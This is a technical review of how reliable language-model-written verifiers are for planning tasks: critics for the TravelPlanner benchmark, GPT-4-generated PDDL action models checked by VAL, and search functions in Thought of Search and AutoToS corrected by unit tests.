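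The benchmark's budget check adds nothing to the total for a hotel or restaurant that it can't find in the database, so it treats an invented hotel as free. The check is unsound without the separate rule that everything must exist in the database. To price a meal, the code takes the first restaurant in the city whose name contains the name in the plan, so a short name can pick up another restaurant's price. The cuisine check ignores meals in the departure city, a condition that Xie and colleagues' description of the rule doesn't mention. A generated critic that followed the published description could therefore disagree with the benchmark, and the disagreement would count against the critic.

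### Which critics produced the gains

In the May paper's best-known result, a loop of proposing, checking and retrying raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 4.4% (8 requests) to 20.6% (37 requests). The critics in that loop were converted from the benchmark's own constraints. The gains in the November paper also came from the benchmarks' own code. Neither paper reports a run with the generated critics.

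The same code therefore determined when the loop stopped and which plans counted as correct, so any plan the critics accepted was sure to pass the scoring. These gains show how much GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o benefit from critics that are perfect by the benchmark's standard. With generated critics, the loop would also accept some bad plans, and nobody has measured how many.

In November Gundawar and colleagues wrote that the system "can never output any fallacious output". This holds only if the system withholds drafts that still fail the critics' checks when the rounds run out, or labels them as rejected. In the May results, the loop delivered a plan for all 180 requests, but only 37 passed. The other 143 must have been such drafts.

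False rejections could also do more damage in an improved version of the loop. In one experiment, once a critic flagged a room, Gundawar and colleagues removed it from the data for later rounds. For example, a room with a minimum stay of seven nights can never suit a five-day visit. This filter raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%. If a generated critic counted nights wrongly, the same filter would remove suitable rooms for the rest of the search.

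### Eight checks for thirteen rules

The May paper incidentally shows the effect of poor coverage. In one run with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the planner and only the commonsense critics in the loop, 16.7% of the final plans (30 of 180) satisfied all the commonsense constraints, so the critics would have accepted them. Only 2.8% (5 plans) also satisfied the hard constraints. Every critic in that run was correct by the benchmark's definition, but 25 of the 30 plans they would have accepted violated at least one hard constraint.

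The eight generated critics leave a smaller gap. "Validate itinerary" has no exact counterpart among the thirteen rules, but it most likely checks that everything in the plan exists in the database. If so, the critics don't check for house rules, activities in the wrong city, unreasonable routes, conflicting transport or minimum stays. The missing minimum-stay check matters most, because in Xie and colleagues' tests only 29% to 37% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans met that rule when the model had all the information it needed, the lowest rate for any commonsense rule. The papers don't say whether GPT-4-Turbo failed to write these five checks or wasn't asked to.

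The researchers chose the eight checks and told the model the objective of each critic. Kambhampati's group has also had a language model draw up the list of critics for travel plans, under light human supervision. The two travel papers include neither the model's list nor the supervisor's corrections, so readers can't tell how well this worked. A supervisor who knows TravelPlanner's thirteen rules will notice a missing check for the minimum stay, but in a domain where nobody has written the rules down, the supervisor has to think of any missing check unaided.

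Even the thirteen rules are a doubtful standard for such a list. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about common sense and that their criteria reflect their own consensus. For example, the rules forbid eating at the same restaurant twice, which many travellers would happily do. The benchmark also omits some requirements. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which the flight lands the day after departure, too late for the breakfast and sightseeing planned at the destination. None of the thirteen rules, as Xie and colleagues describe them, compares arrival times with the day's activities.

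### Reading the request

The critics can't run until the traveller's request has been split into separate fields for the budget, the group size, the number of days and the special requirements. The validation set supplies these fields, but the test set does not, so Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo extract them from each request. They published neither test scores nor a measure of how accurate the extraction was.

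An error at this stage affects every check that uses the value. If the model reads three travellers as two, the checker in the example counts $600 of flights, $280 of meals and one room, for a total of $1,280. It would then accept the $2,120 trip on a budget of $1,300, even though its arithmetic is correct. TravelPlanner's cost function also stops at the number of days in the request, so if the model reads seven days as five, the function leaves out the cost of the last two. If the model misses a special requirement, the code skips the corresponding check, and a plan can pass without meeting that requirement.

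Misreadings are probably rare on this benchmark, because GPT-4 wrote the requests from the same structured fields and they tend to state the budget and group size plainly. Real travellers write things like "me, my sister and her two kids" and mention the budget in a later message. But since there are only a few fields, a system could ask the traveller to confirm them before it starts planning, which would catch misreadings that no later check can detect.

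A language model can also convert the plan before the checker sees it. In the original benchmark, planners wrote their itineraries in ordinary prose, and GPT-4-Turbo converted them into structured data for the scripts to check. *TREK* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, notes that TravelPlanner scores depend partly on this conversion. The May version of the loop also used a language model to convert plans. In the November version, the planner had to write structured data itself, which removed a step where the checker could receive a different plan from the one the traveller reads.

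### Rules that a solver can use

A different design gives better data on rules written by a model. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the constraints for each request as code and passed them to a solver, a program that searches for a plan satisfying all of them. The solver never breaks a constraint it receives, so if its plan fails the benchmark's scoring, the model's constraints were probably wrong or incomplete.

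At best, this method passed 93.3% of the validation requests and 93.9% of the test requests, while OpenAI's o1-preview passed 10% by itself. The model had much more help than in the budget experiment. Its prompts included three requests that people had broken down into steps, with human-written code for almost every kind of step. The result shows that GPT-4 and similar models could adapt correct rules to new requests, but it is weaker evidence that they could have written those rules unaided.

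Yuan and colleagues later reran the method with DeepSeek-V3, an open model, and the errors can be counted from their percentages. The solver returned plans for 162 of the 180 requests, and 153 of them passed. The other nine, 5.6% of the returned plans, failed only on the budget. Five of the nine were for a single traveller, so room sharing can't explain them. The rerun doesn't identify the cause. The solver returned no plan for the remaining 18 requests, although each has at least one solution. The constraints may have been too strict, the code may have crashed, or the solver may have run out of time.

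The result depended heavily on the model. With Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, 42 of the 102 plans the solver returned broke a rule. These figures are shares of accepted plans, so they can't be compared with the false acceptance rates given earlier for direct judging. They also come from researchers who were testing a rival method. Still, the budget seems to have been the hardest rule for a capable model to write correctly, even with examples to copy.

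### Where the scores stand in 2026

The best TravelPlanner scores are now above 90%, about the level that Hao and colleagues reached in 2024. In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported 94.4% when their system was given the relevant information and 91.7% when it had to collect it. Their method splits a trip into transport, meals, attractions and accommodation, has a model plan each part separately, and then checks shared limits such as the budget across the parts. Without that coordination, the score fell from 91.7% to 75.6%. DeepSeek-V3, the model the system uses, scored only 1.7% when asked directly for a plan.

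Two other systems from 2026 scored lower. *AutoRefine* (2026) passed 145 requests (80.6%). It turns records of past runs into reusable skills, specialised subagents, and rules that act as local guards on the agent's actions. Removing the rules reduced the number of passes by two, a difference well within chance, while removing the skills reduced it by 36. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reached 65.6% with GPT-4o. In the same comparison, simple prompting methods with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, passed between 7% and 15%.

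In Jeong and colleagues' system, a filter removes options that violate the budget or other constraints before the model chooses, so the model doesn't have to check those constraints itself. The filter needs correct pricing rules, and the score doesn't show whether a language model could write them.

TravelPlanner scores also leave out much of what travellers want. The benchmark doesn't test whether a plan meets unstated preferences, as *TREK* points out, or whether a planner can identify what makes a request impossible. *Trip+* (2026) tests planning over several turns of conversation, and found that agents often did poorly at keeping to the traveller's earlier requests and at matching the trip to the traveller's profile. It uses written rules to check whether a plan meets the stated requirements, but relies on a language model to judge how tiring or rushed the trip would be.

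## Household robot: a model of actions extracted from GPT-4

The critics in the travel experiments were complete programs, and nobody published their code. In a May 2023 experiment, GPT-4 instead wrote an action model in PDDL, which VAL used to check plans. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) prints GPT-4's actions together with the errors that experts found in them. The International Planning Competition was already using VAL by 2003, so a wrong result almost certainly comes from the files it receives.

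The main test domain had a household robot with one arm and 22 actions, such as opening a cabinet, slicing fruit and emptying a vacuum cleaner. Because a robot arm is less flexible than a human one, some rules for its actions are stricter than a person would need. For example, the robot may take food out of a lunch box only if the box is on an open surface such as a countertop. The other two domains came from planning competitions. Logistics has trucks and planes, and in Tyreworld a robot changes a flat tyre.

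### How GPT-4 wrote the actions

GPT-4 wrote the action model one action at a time. Each prompt contained instructions, two worked examples from Blocksworld, a description of the robot's world, and a short description of the action in ordinary language, often with a few of its conditions. It also listed the *predicates* defined so far, which are the kinds of fact the action model can express, such as "the robot is holding ?x".

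The list of predicates started empty. Whenever GPT-4 needed a new predicate, it defined one and explained it in a sentence, and the list for the next action included it. After the last action, the researchers ran the whole process again with the full list. The second pass helps because GPT-4 may write "pick up" before the list has any predicate for open and closed furniture, and so miss the condition that a cabinet must be open.

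Writing all the actions at once might have given GPT-4 a better overview, but the prompt could have become too long for the models of the time. *SPAR* (2025), a system for drones, also generates one action at a time and prompts the model again if a checker finds a syntax error.

Here is GPT-4's uncorrected action for picking something up from a piece of furniture, in standard PDDL layout:

```
(:action pick-up
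  :parameters (?x - householdObject ?y - furnitureAppliance)
  :precondition (and
    (robot-at ?y)
    (object-on ?x ?y)
    (pickupable ?x)
    (not (object-stacked ?x))
    (robot-hand-empty)
    (or (not (openable ?y)) (opened ?y)))
  :effect (and
    (not (object-on ?x ?y))
    (robot-holding ?x)
    (not (robot-hand-empty))))
```

The object is ?x and the furniture is ?y. The robot must be at the furniture with an empty gripper. The object must be on or in the furniture, must be something the robot can pick up, and must not be on top of another object. If the furniture can be opened, it must be open.

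### How VAL rejects a plan

In one of the printed examples, GPT-4 had to plan how to put a fork, a spoon and a knife on the dining table. In its plan, the robot puts down a mug, goes to the dishwasher, opens it and picks up the fork at step 5. At that point, VAL's record of the state contains every fact that "pick up" requires, so VAL deletes the facts that the fork is in the dishwasher and that the gripper is empty, and adds the fact that the robot is holding the fork. If the plan had left out opening the dishwasher, VAL would have stopped at "pick up". At step 7 the robot puts the fork on the table, which empties the gripper again.

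At step 10 the robot tries to take the spoon out of a lunch box in the fridge. This action requires the box to be open and on a flat surface. The box was closed at the start, no step has opened it, and the fridge doesn't count as a flat surface. VAL rejects the plan at this step and reports the unmet preconditions, which GPT-4 translates into ordinary language for the next prompt. The plan is wrong only under this robot's rules, which require it to carry the box to a countertop before opening it. A person could open the box inside the fridge.

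### Fifty-nine errors

Graduate students who knew PDDL marked the errors in the action models. The table compares the number of errors with the size of the corrected models, measured in parameters and literals. A literal is a single fact or its negation in a precondition or effect.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5-Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | over 218 |
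| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | over 94 |
| Total | 41 | 433 | 59 | over 350 |

Three of the 59 errors counted in GPT-4's output were syntax errors, and 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions. The count excludes the syntax errors that were easiest to catch, such as two predicates with the same name, which simple scripts had already caught.

GPT-4 made about one error for every five parameters and literals in the household domain, but only one for every 27 in the other two. The household rules were more complicated, and GPT-4 may also have memorized parts of the competition domains, which were public long before 2023. The household error rate is probably the better estimate for a new domain.

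Once someone had found an error, GPT-4 could usually fix it. The experts sent 59 messages in plain language to correct the 56 factual errors. One was a message they had to repeat, and two corrected new errors that GPT-4 had introduced while fixing others. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less reliable. When told that planes can only land at airports, it required the destination to be an airport but not the departure point, while GPT-4 required both to be airports.

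The method is meant for people who don't know PDDL, who would read a translation of each action in ordinary language. But experts found these errors, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 can apply corrections but doesn't show whether ordinary users would notice the errors. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a person could approve a faulty model by mistake.

### Missing and superfluous preconditions

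The most serious fault in the "pick up" action is that it doesn't include the precondition that nothing is on top of the object. Suppose a notebook is lying on an atlas, and the plan's next step is to pick up the atlas. The robot is at the table, its gripper is empty, and the atlas isn't on top of anything else, so every listed precondition holds and VAL accepts the step. GPT-4 had defined a predicate for an object with nothing on top of it, but didn't use it here. In the corrected version, VAL rejects the plan unless the robot first removes the notebook.

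An unnecessary precondition can make VAL reject a plan that would work. GPT-4's action for emptying the vacuum cleaner into a trash can has this fault and also lacks a precondition it needs. It requires the container to be openable and open, but doesn't require it to be a trash can. VAL would therefore accept a plan to empty the dust into an open fridge and reject a plan to empty it into a bin without a lid.

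A missing precondition can cause only false acceptances, and an extra one only false rejections. Preconditions don't change the state, so a plan passes through the same states in any two action models with the same effects. Removing a precondition therefore only removes a check that could have rejected the plan, and adding one only adds such a check.

A superfluous precondition can make an action impossible. GPT-4's action for putting an object into a bowl required the object to be in the gripper and on the furniture at the same time, so VAL would have rejected every plan that used it. A precondition that replaces the correct one can make VAL both reject valid plans and accept invalid ones. GPT-4's slicing action required the food to be directly on the furniture instead of on the cutting board, so VAL would have rejected plans to slice food on the board and accepted plans to slice it on the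 bare counter.

Errors in effects can also make VAL accept a bad plan or reject a good one. GPT-3.5-Turbo's action for moving around the house put the robot in its new location without removing it from the old one. VAL would then accept a plan in which the robot picks up an apple in a place it has already left. GPT-4's action for unfastening a wheel hub left out that the robot ends up holding the nut, so VAL would reject a later step that puts the nut back.

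False rejections are easier to discover. If the planner finds no plan, Guan and colleagues suggest asking the user for a plan that should work and using VAL to find the step where it fails. A missing precondition, by contrast, may stay hidden until a person notices an impossible step or the robot fails to carry it out.

### Planning with the corrected models

Guan and colleagues then tried the action models on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks. They supplied the starting state of each task, and GPT-4 translated the user's request into a formal goal.

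| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward (conventional planner) | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 received feedback up to eight times per task, but it often repeated the same plan. Fast Downward failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal.

All of these results come from action models that people had already corrected, so they show how useful a good action model is. Guan and colleagues did not report false acceptance or false rejection rates for the uncorrected models, which had 59 errors. They also did not test whether GPT-4's plans tended to break the rules that its action model had left out.

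Even the corrected models couldn't express every requirement. Some requests specified an order, for example to mash a potato only after heating it. The existing predicates couldn't represent this order, so VAL would have accepted a plan that mashed the potato first. Temporal logic, which some other verifiers use, can express such an order. GPT-4's plans all followed the requested order, although many failed for other reasons. The conventional planner occasionally left a knife on the toaster, which most people would avoid but no rule in the model forbids.

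### Testing whether two action models are equivalent

Counting errors by hand is slow, and the count doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) points out that two actions can have different conditions and still behave identically. For instance, if an action requires the robot to be holding an object, also requiring that the object can be picked up makes no difference.

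A better standard is operational equivalence, which the survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes as agreement about which sequences of actions are valid plans. Nobody can check every sequence, so Oswald and colleagues use a sample. They have a planner list up to 100 of the shortest plans for each of a few solvable problems, first under the true action model and then under the generated one. VAL then checks each plan against the other model.

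Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, turn this test into a score. Let P be the plans sampled from the true model and V all the plans that are valid in it, and let P′ and V′ be the same for the generated model. The score for one problem is

½ × ( |P ∩ V′| / |P| + |P′ ∩ V| / |P′| )

The first fraction is the share of sampled valid plans that the generated model accepts, so it equals one minus the false rejection rate on that sample. The second is the share of plans made with the generated model that are valid, which corresponds to the share of accepted plans that are valid.

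GPT-4's "pick up" action shows how the score works. If the task is to hold the atlas, the missing precondition doesn't invalidate any good plan, so the first fraction is 100%. But the generated model also allows plans that pull the atlas out from under the notebook. If these make up 40 of the 100 sampled plans, the second fraction is 60% and the score is 80%. A model that wrongly rejected 40% of good plans and allowed no bad ones would also score 80%, so anyone using the model as a verifier should look at the two fractions separately.

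A perfect score doesn't prove equivalence either. If none of the test problems has one object on top of another, the faulty "pick up" action passes. Other tests check more than the shortest plans. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) runs random sequences of actions in both the generated model and another model's simulation, then compares the results. This once exposed a rule that let a character walk into a hole in the ice. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) includes plans that must fail at a particular step. A plan that grabs the atlas first would be a good test of this kind, because a verifier without the precondition would accept it.

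The best model in the 2024 study, Llama 2 70B, had to write one action at a time for domains that were otherwise correct. It produced valid PDDL 94% of the time, but the resulting domain passed the equivalence test only 25% of the time. In another 44% of cases, the planner found no plan. Unless the planner had run out of time, VAL would have rejected every plan for those problems.

The 2026 study set the harder task of writing all the actions in a domain. GPT-5 mini, a small model, scored 54% on average across eight domains without feedback, and only 17 of 160 attempts were perfect. Even in Blocksworld, a textbook domain for decades, only four of 20 attempts were perfect. The best form of feedback raised the average to 72%, but no form gave more than 35 perfect attempts. The study didn't test the leading models.

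Some of the feedback came from good plans that the generated model had rejected. This kind can reveal only false rejections. Other feedback came from *landmarks*, which are sets of actions where every valid plan must include at least one action from each set. If a plan from the generated model skips a landmark, the model allows a shortcut that the real domain doesn't. Neither kind was better in every domain. Both need a correct model or known good plans, which someone working in a new domain may not have.

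### Files that work but describe the wrong world

Developers who have no correct action model to compare against often check only whether a PDDL file parses and whether a planner can find a plan with it. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) added a further test by running the plans in a simulated environment. Its system, also called PDDLCoder, lets a language model write and edit PDDL files, run a planner on them, and use a second prompt to review the resulting plan. The table covers 106 problems in four domains. NL2Plan is an earlier system with a fixed sequence of steps.

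| System | Invalid file | No plan found | Plan fails in the environment | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| The same without the plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder with Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| NL2Plan with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |

With Gemma, 96 pairs of files parsed and yielded a plan, but 31 of those plans (32%) failed. With DeepSeek, nine of 104 plans failed. A separate step converts plans into the environment's action names. It succeeded 98.1% of the time on correct plans, so it may have caused a few of these failures.

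In one of the domains, a robot arm has to move coloured rings between pegs. The models often write rules that let the arm take a ring from underneath another, which repeats the error in GPT-4's "pick up" action. Laule and colleagues created this domain, so the models were unlikely to have seen it before. DeepSeek solved 93% of the ring problems with the plan review and 40% without it.

PDDLCoder's overall success rate of 89.6% does not measure how well its files would work as verifiers, because the environment tests only one plan per problem. A file that rejects most good plans still passes if the planner finds one that works, and so does a file that allows impossible actions the planner happens not to use. Laule and colleagues do not claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals.

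VAL can't detect such faults if it checks the plan against the file the planner used, because it then confirms only that the plan fits that file. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking on PDDL task files. They supplied correct action models, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote a task file from each problem's description in ordinary language. The system accepted a file if it parsed, matched the action model, led to a plan that VAL approved, and passed a language model's review.

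Part of the test used Planetarium, the benchmark that produced the low PDDL translation scores Dantas and colleagues cite. With a worked example in the prompt, the system accepted 35 of 60 files, but 12 of those 35 were not equivalent to the correct file. In tasks involving time or quantities, it accepted 73% of files, but only 7% matched the reference. Many of the others may still have been right, because the comparison for these tasks was strict and a task can have more than one correct description. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of high acceptance and less reliable matching.

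Asking a language model to review the PDDL is not a reliable way to find errors of meaning. *Text2World* (2025) reports that a model looking for such errors in generated action models was right 55% of the time, close to chance. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had rejected eight of the 17 faithful files and accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones.

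The plan review in PDDLCoder worked much better, perhaps because the reviewer saw a plan and the task description but not the PDDL. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a missing precondition is easier to notice from a plan that pulls an atlas out from under a notebook than from the PDDL file. Someone approving a generated action model could therefore use a planner to find the shortest plans the model allows on a few awkward problems, and read those plans as well as the rules.

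## Search puzzles: generated rules corrected by unit tests

A language model can also write the rules of a planning problem in an ordinary programming language. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the rules for four kinds of puzzle in Python, while a person pointed out the mistakes. A follow-up replaced that person with *unit tests*, small automatic checks that compare a program's output with a known answer.

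### Two functions and a search

The model writes two functions. The *successor function* takes a state and returns every state that one move can lead to. The *goal test* takes a state and returns true if it is a goal.

In Game of 24, a state is the list of numbers the player has left. From [1, 1, 4, 6], the player can multiply 4 by 6, which leaves [1, 1, 24]. Multiplying the two 1s leaves [24, 1], and one more multiplication leaves [24], the goal. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can give up to six results, so there are at most 36 states after one move and 4,573 in the whole game.

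Breadth-first search, an ordinary search algorithm, tries all sequences of one move, then all sequences of two, and so on until it reaches a state that passes the goal test. If both functions are right and the computer has enough time, the search finds a shortest solution whenever one exists.

The same two functions can also verify plans. A short program checks that each state in a plan is among the successors of the state before it, and that the last state passes the goal test. This takes little computation even when searching takes a lot. By the same count as above, a game with six numbers has over 24 million positions, but a solution has only five moves to check.

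In earlier designs, such as Tree of Thoughts, the language model took part in the search itself. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes the method as a structured search over pieces of text, each of which may stand for a single move. Tree of Thoughts needed about 100 model calls for each Game of 24 puzzle and solved 75% of a sample of 100. Katz and colleagues needed 2.2 calls on average to get both functions. The search then took under seven seconds in total to solve all 1,361 puzzles that they counted as solvable.

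The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each kind of puzzle. All five pairs of functions also solved all 502 Blocksworld problems, all 4,000 questions from a logic benchmark called PrOntoQA, and all 20 small crosswords, for which the researchers supplied ten candidate answers per clue. These three kinds of puzzle took between 2.6 and 3.8 calls to GPT-4 on average.

### The human debugger

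Katz and colleagues assumed a user who could read the code and judge whether it was valid. Their published transcripts suggest that this user sometimes got the right code for the wrong reason.

In one Game of 24 transcript, GPT-4's successor function removed the two chosen numbers by value instead of by position. If the player adds 1 and 4 in [1, 1, 4, 6], this deletes both 1s and leaves [6, 5] instead of [1, 6, 5]. The user didn't point this out, and commented instead that the code should handle subtraction and division giving different results in different orders. The code already did this by trying every pair in both orders. But GPT-4 rewrote the function to remove numbers by position, which fixed the fault.

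In a Blocksworld transcript, the user asked GPT-4 to replace a shallow copy with a deep copy, but the version of the code printed in the transcript already used deep copies. A shallow copy of a state shares its inner lists with the original, so changing a list in one also changes it in the other. This is a common bug in this kind of code.

### Soundness and completeness of each function

*Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines what makes each function correct. Let S_G be the set of goal states, A the set of actions, and f(s, a) the state reached by taking action a in state s.

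- The goal test is sound if isgoal(s) is false for every s ∉ S_G, and complete if isgoal(s) is true for every s ∈ S_G.
- The successor function is sound if succ(s) ⊆ {⟨a, f(s, a)⟩ | a ∈ A} for every s, and complete if succ(s) ⊇ {⟨a, f(s, a)⟩ | a ∈ A} for every s.

A sound successor function lists only legal moves, and a complete one lists every legal move. If both functions are sound, every solution the search returns is correct. If both are also complete, a search that ends without finding a solution proves that none exists. A verifier built from the two functions is sound if both are sound, and complete if both are complete.

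A verifier needs a successor function that generates every valid move, but a search can sometimes work without some of them. One of GPT-4's successor functions for Game of 24 always subtracted the smaller number from the larger, so it never produced a negative number. It is incomplete by the definition, but a search using it can still find a solution whenever one exists, because a player can rearrange any solution to avoid negative numbers. A verifier built on this function, however, would reject valid solutions that use them. Given 1, 2, 5, 8, for example, a player could compute 1 − 5 = −4, then 2 − 8 = −6, then −4 × −6 = 24, and the verifier would reject the first step.

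The goal tests have a similar weakness. Three of the five that GPT-4 wrote require the last number to equal 24 exactly. The numbers 3, 3, 8, 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but Python rounds the intermediate results and gets 23.99999999999999, so these goal tests would return false. The other two allow a small tolerance. The difference evidently didn't matter for the 1,361 puzzles that every version solved.

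### Four steps in place of the debugger

Cao and colleagues built AutoToS, a system that feeds test results back to the model. They presented an early version at a 2024 workshop, and the language models in the study date from that year.

**Step 1** asks the model for both functions, using mostly the same prompts as Thought of Search.

**Step 2** runs the goal test on states already known to be goals or non-goals. In Game of 24, the function must accept [24] and reject five other lists: the empty list, [3], [24, 1], [1, 6, 4] and [1, 1, 4, 6]. If the model's function only compares the first number with 24, it will accept [24, 1], although the player still has to use the 1. A search with this function would stop a move too early, and a verifier would accept the unfinished solution. AutoToS reports the failing state to the model and asks it to think through what a goal state is, explain why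 the function got this one wrong, and revise the function. This repeats until the function passes all the goal tests or the model reaches its call limit.

**Step 3** checks for illegal moves. AutoToS runs the search on a few example problems and monitors every call. It reports an error if a function takes longer than one second, or if the successor function alters the state it started from, as it would with the shallow-copy bug. Cao and colleagues call an optional third check, which varies by domain, a *partial soundness test* because it catches only some illegal moves. In Game of 24, it requires each new list to be exactly one number shorter than the last. Their example of a failure is the move from [1, 1, 4, 6] to [6, 5], the same fault as in the transcript. When the search stops, AutoToS also checks that the final state is a goal. If it isn't, the process returns to step 2.

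**Step 4**, also optional, checks for missing moves. AutoToS compares the successor function's output with successors that the test's author has listed. If any are missing, it sends them to the model and goes back to step 3. For [1, 1, 4, 6], the list includes [−5, 1, 4], which comes from 1 − 6, so this step would catch the function that avoids negative numbers.

A goal test that requires exactly 24 would pass all six checks in step 2. So would one that accepts [24, 7], because [24, 1] is the only test state that contains 24 and another number. The model also receives each case its code fails, so it could in principle fix only that case. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), which applies a similar idea to the rules of games, puts the unit tests in the prompt and tells the model not to copy them.

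### Results

Cao and colleagues tested five models on the four earlier kinds of puzzle and on Sokoban. They ran each combination five times and allowed up to ten model calls per function. They measured accuracy as the share of problems solved, and in Blocksworld and Sokoban they counted a solution only if it was as short as possible.

The table gives the Blocksworld results without the partial soundness test. Each cell has the best of the five runs, then the mean in brackets.

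| Model | First code | Soundness tests passed | Completeness tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% (52%) | 100% (72%) | 100% (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 100% (47%) | 100% (83%) | 100% (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% (0%) | 100% (89%) | 100% (89%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% (0%) | 37% (19%) | 100% (80%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% (0%) | 11% (5%) | No run got this far |

In Game of 24 and PrOntoQA, every model averaged 100% at the last stage. The larger models needed between 2.0 and 6.6 calls on average across the five domains, close to the number Katz and colleagues needed with a human debugger. These models rarely needed feedback on the goal test, and most errors were in the successor function.

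The means at the later stages cover only the runs that reached them, so a mean can rise because bad runs drop out. In a second set of Blocksworld runs, with the partial soundness test, GPT-4o-mini's mean rose from 21% to 83% between the last two stages while its best score stayed at 83%, so the loss of failed runs could account for the whole rise.

Five runs is also a small sample. GPT-4o's first code averaged 52% in the runs above but scored 100% in every run of the second set. The model had not yet received any feedback, so the partial soundness test can't have caused the difference.

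Picking the best of five runs requires checking which plans are valid, and Cao and colleagues could do this because they had a separate validator for every domain. A user who has only the generated code can't tell which run is best, so the mean is a better guide to what that user would get than the best-of-five figures.

### Stones in the same place

In Sokoban, a player pushes stones around a grid until each one is on a marked square. The player can't pull a stone or push one into a wall or another stone. Cao and colleagues used 11 problems from a 2008 planning competition, all easy enough for a conventional planner to solve in under five seconds.

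The partial soundness test for Sokoban checks that the player and the stones are all in different places. This is an *invariant*, meaning it holds in every state that legal moves can reach. The table again shows the best and mean of five runs, and "final" means that the completeness tests had passed.

| Model | First code, no invariant | Final, no invariant | First code, with invariant | Final, with invariant |
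|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% (56%) | 100% (76%) | 100% (76%) | 100% (93%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 100% (20%) | 100% (20%) | 100% (56%) | 100% (96%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% (58%) | 100% (95%) | 100% (36%) | 100% (73%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 82% (82%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (97%) |

The invariant most clearly helped the two smallest models, which never solved a problem without it. Llama 3.1 405B did worse with it, but its first code was also worse in those runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

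Cao and colleagues explain one of the zeros. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a helper function to decide whether a square is clear, but the function checked only for walls, so the player could walk onto a stone or push one stone into another. The prompt had stated that a square is clear only if neither the player nor a stone occupies it, but the model left this rule out of the function.

AutoToS gave no feedback because all the unit tests passed. The completeness test checks only whether the function's output includes the known legal moves, so it passes even if the output also includes illegal ones. The search in step 3 checks only whether the last state is a goal, which it can be even if the player walked through a stone to get there. Without the invariant, no step checks the moves themselves against the rules of Sokoban.

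In Python the invariant fits on one line:

```
len({player, *stones}) == len(stones) + 1
```

The braces make a set, which keeps only one copy of each position, so if two things share a square, the set is too small and the check fails. Whoever writes the check doesn't need to know the right move in any state. AutoToS applies the check to every state that the search generates on the example problems, so the first time the faulty function puts two stones together, the model gets an error message containing that state. A list of three hand-made examples is much less likely to include a state that exposes the fault.

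An invariant can still miss many errors. The Sokoban check would pass even if the generated rules let the player pull a stone or step into a wall, because the player and the stones would all still be in different places.

### A block that disappears

The Blocksworld invariant misses an error that Cao and colleagues found in code from three of the five models. The arm must be empty to unstack a block, but the code from GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models checked that the block was clear and not that the arm was empty. If the arm is already holding a block, the new block overwrites it, and the old one disappears from the state.

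Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to put C on D. A correct plan has six steps: unstack A, put it down, unstack B, put it down, pick up C, stack it on D. Under the faulty rule, the arm can unstack B while holding A, so the plan takes only five. Breadth-first search tries shorter plans first, so it returns the impossible five-step plan. A search for the shortest plan tends to return plans that rely on missing preconditions. VAL rejects this plan because it requires the arm to be empty before unstacking. The fault has no effect in problems where the arm never needs to take a second block.

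The invariant for this domain is that the number of clear blocks equals the number of blocks on the table, since every tower has one top and one bottom. When the arm unstacks B from C, B stops being clear, C becomes clear, and nothing changes on the table. The two numbers therefore still match, even though A is gone. Counting all the blocks, whether on the table, on another block or in the arm, would catch the fault.

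The completeness test doesn't check for this error either, because it reports only missing moves. Cao and colleagues write that feedback in later rounds often fixed the error anyway. A model that rewrites a whole function to correct one fault may also correct another, as GPT-4 did in the Game of 24 transcript, or it may introduce a new one.

### What passing the tests establishes

Cao and colleagues say in their paper that they have no guarantee that the code improves from one round to the next or that the tests cover every case, so the functions may be unsound or incomplete even when all the tests pass. They are less careful on their project page, where they describe AutoToS as working "without sacrificing formal guarantees". Those guarantees belong to the search algorithm and hold only if the generated functions are correct, which the tests can't establish.

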